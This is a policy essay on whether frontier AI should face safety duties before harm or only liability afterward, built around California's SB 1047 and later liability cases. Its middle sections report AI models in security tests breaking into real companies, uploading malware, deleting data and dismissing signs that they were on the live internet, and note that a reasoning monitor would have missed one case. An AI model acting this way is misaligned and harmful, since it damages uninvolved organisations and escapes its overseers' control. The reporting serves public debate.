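# Should Frontier AI Be Regulated Before Catastrophic Harm or Only After?

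## The question and the California bill that made it concrete

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, train them with enormous computing power and offer them for almost any purpose, from writing software to answering medical questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers have been working out what obligations these companies should have to the public. Some of the concern is about catastrophic harm. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and technology executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other experts think that risk is exaggerated, and some of them think it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discriminatory automated decisions.

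In the dispute over regulating frontier AI, one side wants the law to impose safety duties on developers before any catastrophe. The other wants it to punish harmful uses and compensate victims once someone can show harm.

Pre-harm ("ex ante") rules are legal duties that apply to a developer before any harm has occurred. A drug manufacturer, for example, has to run trials and win a regulator's consent before it sells a drug. After-harm ("ex post") remedies are the lawsuits, penalties and compensation that follow an injury. If a toaster catches fire, its owner can sue the maker, and the prospect of such suits gives the maker a reason to build safer toasters. Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI in a given setting, rather than how a developer builds or releases a model. Fraud law works this way, because cheating a pensioner out of her savings is a crime whether it is done by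 letter, by telephone or with a cloned voice.

Drug approval is a form of licensing, the strictest kind of pre-harm regulation, because no drug can be sold without the government's permission. Milder pre-harm rules might only require a company to run tests or publish a plan. Choosing to regulate uses determines what a law targets but not when it applies. A rule about uses can also apply before harm, for instance by requiring a hospital to test a diagnostic system before relying on it.

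### What the final bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on February 7, 2024. It never became law, but its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is still the best place to compare the two approaches because it contains both rules that apply before harm occurs and remedies that apply afterward.

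The bill applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations (a cutoff known as a compute threshold) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer under the bill if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

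The duties all concerned what the bill called critical harm, which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
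- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

A developer had to meet most of the bill's requirements before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to shut it down promptly. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, which matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send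 it to the attorney general.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. But the developer did not need government approval, so the bill did not create a licensing system. The developer had up to 30 days after first putting the model to use to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

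The bill would have required an outside auditor to check developers' compliance every year from January 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters. They could not have stopped employees, contractors or unpaid advisers from taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or retaliated against those who did. Employees could have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law.

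Under the bill, the attorney general could fine a developer for breaching its safety duties only by showing that the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that it posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. A single injury caused by a violation was enough, even if it was not a critical harm.

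The attorney general could have sought an injunction even if nobody had been hurt. This court order could have made a developer write a missing protocol or hold back a dangerous model. The smaller fines on auditors and on operators of large computing clusters did not depend on harm either. The bill also voided any contract clause that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

### How the fines moved

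The condition on fines was added late. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) complained in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the bill still let the state sue developers for large penalties where no harm had occurred. Testing had to give "reasonable assurance" that a system would not cause a catastrophe. An earlier version also widened the crime of perjury and set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology.

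Anthropic would not support that bill. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions work. The company had spent months writing its own policy for catastrophic risk, and it found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It asked the legislature to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they would decide what went in it. If a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had committed the act that caused it.

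The letter defended that last step by comparing AI developers with laptop makers. A court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of its laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it, but an AI developer can, at least in principle, train a model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic was asking for softer enforcement against companies like itself, but also for clearer liability, which companies are reluctant to request.

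On August 15 the committee passed a heavily amended bill. Wiener had proposed the amendments in response to various stakeholders, including Anthropic, according to *California AI Legislation* in the AI Safety Newsletter. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored the bill. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard, which requires the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances. Critics said even this standard required too much confidence about what a model could never be used for. Supporters answered that it did not require certainty and that existing law already held developers to it.

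Setting Anthropic's requests beside the final text gives a fair idea of how much it got.

| Request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Enforce before harm only against missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risk | Developer fines for safety breaches need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions do not |
| Let the quality of the protocol count in judging reasonable care | Yes, as one of four considerations |
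| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but some powers pass to the Government Operations Agency |
| Drop perjury | Yes |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, still 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees as whistleblowers | No, contractors too |
| Remove the catch-all fourth kind of critical harm | No |

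The final bill was in one respect more lenient on fines than Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic had accepted enforcement against a company that produced no protocol at all. Under the final text, such a company faced an injunction but could be fined only if its failure led to harm or an imminent threat.

In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway" between the original and the version it had proposed, and judged that the benefits now likely outweighed the drawbacks. It described pre-harm enforcement as "substantially narrowed" but still had two concerns. The attorney general could seek injunctions over any part of the bill before harm occurred, which Anthropic thought left room for overreach. The Government Operations Agency could also issue binding rules for auditors, and because auditors would judge whether a company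 had taken "reasonable care", those rules might bring back prescriptive standards.

The amendments therefore changed the penalties more than the duties. Developers still had to plan, test and submit to audits before anything went wrong, but large fines mostly applied only after something had.

### Who stood where

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1 in May, so opposition grew over the summer even as the bill got milder.

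"Let's not wait for something bad to happen," Wiener told TechCrunch in arguing for the bill, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California and the youth-led group Encode. Much of its intellectual support came from four professors: the AI researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. On September 9, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, which put many of them at odds with their employers. More than 120 Hollywood artists signed another such letter, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote in support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the bill.

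Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted federal regulation and said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, while Meta warned that it would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, largely in defense of startups and open-weight models. Academics including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also opposed it.

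Democrats were also divided over the bill. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it as a Democratic legislature was about to pass it. In a letter of August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" with its structure.

### What the polls measured

Both sides had polls on SB 1047. Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely California voters on August 9–12 for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in support and 46% opposed. Respondents had just read that AI might bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay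 tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that some people expected companies to leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill. It also described the bill poorly, since the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

A month later, a YouGov poll of 1,136 registered voters nationwide found that 78% supported the bill and 80% wanted Newsom to sign it. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, reported the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The question described a bill under which companies would test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. It didn't mention any costs or objections.

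The 50-point gap is not due to wording alone. One poll sampled Californians and the other the whole country, and the Chamber's came before the amendments. Still, few voters can have held firm views about a technical bill, and many were probably reacting to the description they were given.

Two better polls of likely California voters suggest that support was real but softer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill then at the Mercatus Center. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it when given one argument from each side. The margin narrowed to 48% against 33% when respondents instead saw lists of the prominent people and groups on each side, with their arguments. USC had no stake in the bill, and its *State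 poll* (2024) found 56.9% in support, 14.7% opposed, and more than a quarter taking neither side.

By 2026 the general idea was more popular than the bill had been in either of those surveys. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The question does mention a trade-off, but it leaves out who would set the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them, which is what most of the fight over SB 1047 was about. In the same poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more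 about autonomous AI agents, so people can support rules for developers while worrying mainly about users.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but he told the Senate that he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (Newsom, 2024). He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and he rejected the view that California should not regulate risks to national security.

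He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a false sense of security, he argued, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's text partly supports his objection. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million cost floor would still have exempted cheaper models, however dangerous they were.

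He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model is used in a high-risk environment, in critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model doing something trivial would face stringent standards, he wrote, because it was large. This objection is in tension with his point about small models. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy might be a wider rule on developers, triggered by what a model can do. But if the danger depends on the setting, the remedy is to regulate uses, which places most of the duties on whoever deploys the model there. Newsom did not choose between these remedies. He asked for a framework based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. SB 53, which California adopted the following year, still focused on frontier developers but relied mainly on disclosure.

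## The case for and against binding developers before harm

Whether to act before a catastrophe is partly a question of cost. A simple rule, which nobody in the SB 1047 debate used and which is only an illustration, helps to sort the arguments. Acting first pays when

p × e × H > S

Here, p is the chance that a catastrophe comes before any warning clear enough to act on, e is the share of that risk the rules would remove, and H is the harm from the catastrophe. S is what society would save by waiting, including the cost of compliance and the value of products the rules would delay.

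Suppose H is $500 billion, S is $2 billion and the rules would remove half the risk. Acting first then pays if p is above 0.8%, because 0.8% × 0.5 × $500 billion = $2 billion. At the roughly $13 million per life that US regulators use, $500 billion corresponds to about 38,000 deaths. The break-even p rises tenfold, to 8%, if either the rules remove only 5% of the risk or they cost $20 billion. Spending $2 billion to prevent a single harm of $500 million, the smallest amount of damage that SB 1047 counted as critical, would not pay even if the harm were certain. The case for pre-harm rules therefore depends on disasters much bigger than the bill's minimum.

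### How likely a catastrophe is, and how bad

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) makes the best-known case that p and H are large enough. The professors warned that people could use AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the danger would grow as companies built agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but thought some could emerge within years and judged them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and precautions. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" because it required no license and let companies assess their own risks.

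In 2017, Elon Musk told US governors that AI was a rare case for proactive regulation, because by the time lawmakers reacted it would be too late.

The professors compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which regulation has helped to make very safe. But much of that regulation followed disasters. In 1938, Congress first required drugmakers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, a year after a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The comparison supports the view that rules that apply before harm occurs can make products safe, but it doesn't show that lawmakers must write those rules before the first disaster. To conclude that, one must also believe that the first AI disaster could be too large to learn from.

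Some investors dismissed these scenarios as science fiction. The professors answered that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This is a weak reply, because a company pays for tests and audits whether or not the danger is real. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a more serious version of the criticism, that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the bill addressed dangers well short of extinction, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. The legislature was also considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on the harms Lofgren had listed.

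Later evidence on what models can do has favored the professors. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. But the professors had also predicted that within a year it would be more evident that removing the bill's basic measures was a mistake, and no catastrophe occurred in that year.

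### The break-ins of 2026

By 2026 there was direct evidence that frontier models could attack real targets without anyone intending it. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information needed for a task (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found break-ins at three outside organizations, then found a fourth incident in August. Meta reported a break-in that same month, and Google confirmed three in September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

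The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all began in cybersecurity tests run with Irregular, an outside company. In Anthropic's and Google's exercises, the model had to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve hidden information, but a configuration mistake gave it internet access it should not have had. The fictional company in Google's exercise had the same name as a real one. Google's model, Gemini, guessed passwords in one break-in and used login details from a public repository in the other two.

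In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a September assessment, Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

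These incidents make it hard to dismiss dangerous failures as science fiction, but no mass harm followed and the conditions were unusual. The models had been instructed to hack something, and Anthropic's ran without the safeguards on its public products. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. Gemini stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode.

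People who favor waiting expect small failures to come before large ones, and in this case they did, which is a reason to put p lower. But a warning helps only once somebody notices it and tells the people who can act on it, and that happened slowly here. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. Google's incidents happened in May, and the public learned of them in September.

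### Two economic models of waiting

Economists have studied how quickly to adopt a technology while its dangers are still unknown. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch only when

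gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current belief that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, compared with almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less to someone counting benefits far into the future. Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

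In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that harms come to light only through real use, and that wider use makes a hidden harm more likely to surface. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume what Gans calls "lab learning", in which society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology.

To take invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. The expected payoff in one period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a regulator who could learn nothing would keep AI off the market. But if full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, the regulator can withdraw it if it is and keep it if it isn't. The second period then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, or slightly less after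 discounting, which easily outweighs the first period's expected loss of 0.2.

This works only if the regulator can withdraw the technology. Gans also finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who is optimistic about AI should go more slowly, although a pessimistic one may still want to allow limited use to learn from it.

The two papers disagree about whether people can discover harms without widespread use, and the break-ins of 2026 give some support to each side. Testing revealed the failures, as Acemoglu and Lensman would expect, but it did so because the tests had accidentally reached the real world, which is closer to Gans's view.

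Both papers are about how fast an economy should adopt AI, whereas a law like SB 1047 governs how developers train and release it. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, which is closer to use-based regulation. They also concede that society might learn something from early adoption, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. Gans suggests that more accurate lab testing could be a worthwhile aim for policy, so his model is not an argument against requiring tests.

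### Whether computing power tracks danger

Pre-harm rules can remove risk only from the models they cover, and SB 1047 selected models by training compute and cost. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the thresholds were arbitrary and would soon catch startups, because the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. The bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations was 2.6 times the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta had just released. At 4.1-fold growth, a developer would reach the threshold in about eight months (ln 2.6 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.68 years). xAI released Grok 3 seven months after Llama 3.1, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it was well over the threshold.

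But xAI was spending billions of dollars, and the bill had a $100 million cost floor to keep smaller companies out. Andreessen Horowitz called this floor "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that from investors, but the floor applied to the cost of one training run, not to money raised. As computing got cheaper, a startup could also have trained larger models and stayed exempt. The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, because the draft it was reading lacked the cost floor for fine-tuning that the final bill included. In June 2024, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME that the bill would not have covered any existing system.

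Newsom's worry about cheaper models soon looked more serious. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost $5.6 million. That run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. Part of R1's ability also came from the extra computing it did while answering, which isn't included in a threshold based on training.

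A model's danger also depends on how its developer trains it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 episode in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A compute threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. It is still a practical way to decide which developers have to test, because they can estimate compute before training starts.

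Anthropic's audits before release found no sign of misbehavior this severe. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly wrote that the setting was a simulation. Simpler precautions would have worked better. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, and the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth. So e could be fairly high for rules that require basic security, but much lower for rules that rely on developers to spot dangerous tendencies in advance.

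### What the rules would cost

If ten developers shared a cost of $2 billion, each would pay $200 million. Tests, audits and paperwork are unlikely to cost that much, so S is large mainly if the rules delay useful products or drive developers away.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that large companies have plenty of lawyers while startups must pay for outside counsel, and that auditors had no standard benchmarks to work from. It also warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if the attorney general had it shut down. The firm gave no figure for these costs. Y Combinator argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI, not the developers of the tools.

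Bengio and colleagues replied that only the largest startups could spend $100 million on a model, and that the big developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions. But if companies would take the precautions anyway, the law would add little burden and also remove little risk. Bengio argued in comments to TIME that companies racing for market share would not solve these problems on their own.

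Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener said that people had made similar predictions about the state's privacy law and been wrong. He also argued that moving would not exempt a company from the bill, which covered any developer that did business in the state. The professors thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to give up such a big market. But Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had just held back AI products from the European Union, an even bigger market, because of its rules. Both companies held back only individual products, though, and continued to do business there.

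Open-weight developers face a harder problem, because they can't recall a model or control what others do to it after releasing it. Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would discourage open release and so harm university researchers, who depend on models they can download and study. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, warned that startups would lose access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary ones. Meta was defending its own practice of releasing models openly, but Google, which kept its strongest models closed, also had concerns about the bill.

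Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li that open release is a reason to act early because nobody can undo it. He cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but it had already released the model. Both writers had ties to parties in the dispute. Li's startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, and Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article.

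Bengio also pointed to the limit on the bill's shutdown duty, which addressed one of Li's objections but not another. Before releasing a model, an open-weight developer would still have had to consider what strangers might do with altered copies, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against release. The bill offered researchers a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but computing power could not have replaced advanced models that companies decided to keep closed.

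OpenAI and Lofgren wanted federal rules instead of state ones. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that national security was a federal matter. Bengio also preferred federal rules but considered Congress gridlocked. Wiener wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had not passed major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. Lessig told TIME that no place was better suited to go first than California, where so many of the leading companies are based. This disagreement over who should regulate also affects timing, because federal bills on frontier AI were still pending in late 2026.

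Some in the field had asked for much stricter rules than SB 1047. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, suggested a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Such proposals led to charges of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders use regulation to keep out competitors. Marcus himself warned the senators about rules so burdensome that only big companies could follow them. The charge is more convincing against licensing, which lets a regulator refuse a newcomer, than against SB 1047, which required no approval and exempted models that cost less to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which they would have had little reason to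 do if they had expected it to shield them from competitors.

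## Lawsuits after harm and rules on uses

Most opponents of SB 1047 agreed that the law should deal with dangerous AI, but they wanted it to target people who misuse a model, or the products companies build from it, rather than the model's development.

### Regulating applications instead of models

Andrew Ng, who helped found the research team Google Brain, made the best-known version of this argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He distinguished a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. He argued that if motor makers were liable whenever someone did harm with a motor, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose the beneficial applications as well as the harmful ones.

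Ng added that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He credited the point to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have used email as an example. A phishing message can look just like a marketing message, and the model that drafts it has no information about how the sender will use it.

In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Ng gave examples of applications to regulate, including medical devices, underwriting software and self-driving cars. Such rules can be strict even before any harm occurs. For instance, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling it.

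Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted regulators to leave research and development alone. He argued on X in 2024 that making developers liable for other people's bad uses would stop technology development and would certainly stop the release of open models. He also thought it was far too early to work on controlling superhuman AI. He compared it to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling airliners that cross oceans at near the speed of sound. The comparison is weaker now that developers have models that can hack into real companies.

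Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the broader philosophy "permissionless innovation". In his 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should have to make a strong case that it will do serious harm. He thinks society learns by trial and error, and that policies built around worst-case scenarios keep the best outcomes from happening. He allows exceptions for harm that would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 thought frontier AI might cause that kind of harm, so their dispute with Thierer is largely about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

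In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had misused a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. The point about mass casualties still holds, but the research looks less reassuring since July 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown software flaw that month and used it to break into Hugging Face.

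Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law already covered the worst acts. Federal law makes it a crime to create biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out large cyberattacks. The firm thought a law aimed at AI rather than at bad conduct would add little.

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, was still defending the after-harm approach in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or for an approval process that would replace product liability. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

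Sacks and Ng disagree about what should happen after harm. Sacks relies on product liability to discipline developers, while Ng uses his motor example to argue against making them liable for what other people do. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that existing law already prohibited the worst acts, but also that it gave developers only limited liability. One reason the firm gave was that contracts between developers and users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. If so, the after-harm approach would need new liability law to work, but the firm opposed the new liability in SB 1047.

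### When nobody misused the model

Criminal law punishes the attacker, but it generally doesn't require a developer to prevent an attack, even when the developer could. The threat of prison also does little to deter attackers who expect to die or who live safely abroad.

A motor maker, like the laptop maker in Anthropic's letter, can do little about misuse. But a company that offers a model over the internet runs every request on its own computers, so besides training the model to refuse, it can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Ng replies that these safeguards fail, because users get around them with clever prompts and can train them out of an open-weight model. That is a good reason not to make developers guarantee safety, but a weaker one for not requiring reasonable care.

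The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for the use-based position. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the site for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI was testing experimental models without the safeguards it puts on public ones, and says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

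Rules on uses would not have covered the attack, because no customer had asked for it and OpenAI had not yet released the models. The main federal hacking law covers intentional intrusions by people. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a reason to blame OpenAI, but a company can foresee a risk without intending an attack. A state could write rules for how companies test models, but those rules would regulate developers rather than uses.

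### How a negligence suit would run

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. It would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

People generally owe others reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury, but courts narrow this duty in some cases, especially for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near Los Angeles could not recover income they lost after a huge gas leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Many of the losses from a failed power grid or payment system would also be purely financial.

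Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI breached its duty by taking less than reasonable care. Courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. In its modern form, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the chance of an accident, and L is the loss from the accident. With frontier AI, experts disagree widely about P. OpenAI says every major lab has faced the same problem, which might help it argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, although a court can find a whole industry careless. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, which would be useful evidence for Hugging Face.

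Causation would be fairly easy to prove in this case because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, but it is much harder to prove when a person commits the crime. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, who died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the accused gunman, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026). Florida authorities say the chatbot gave him information about timing, location, weapons and ammunition. Her lawyers will probably have to show that this help made a difference and that the gunman's own choice doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

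Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that harm is hard to trace through an opaque model, and harder when several companies contributed to the product. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives bad advice, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

Finally, Hugging Face would have to prove its losses. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a Hugging Face statement that the agents got into five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A court could make OpenAI pay for the damage and the cleanup, but ordinary damages would not cover the much worse harm the same agents might have caused.

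Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They apply a weaker version to defective products, for which the victim must prove a defect. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take precautions even when a court would never notice their absence, and to consider whether a risky experiment is worth running. But the victim still has to prove causation and damages.

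On December 9, 2026, the European Union will start treating standalone software as a product under its strict liability rules. These rules cover death, injury, property damage and lost data. A judge can presume a defect if the victim shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it too hard to prove. But only individuals can claim compensation, so the rules would not help a company like Hugging Face.

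### Shavell's test

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

A company running a dangerous activity usually knows more about it than a regulator does. This favors liability, which lets the company choose its own precautions. Frontier developers largely fit this description. OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Bonta. Still, a company doesn't know everything if it learns about its own cyberattack from the victim. Governments may know more about some risks, such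 as biological weapons, because much of the relevant information is secret.

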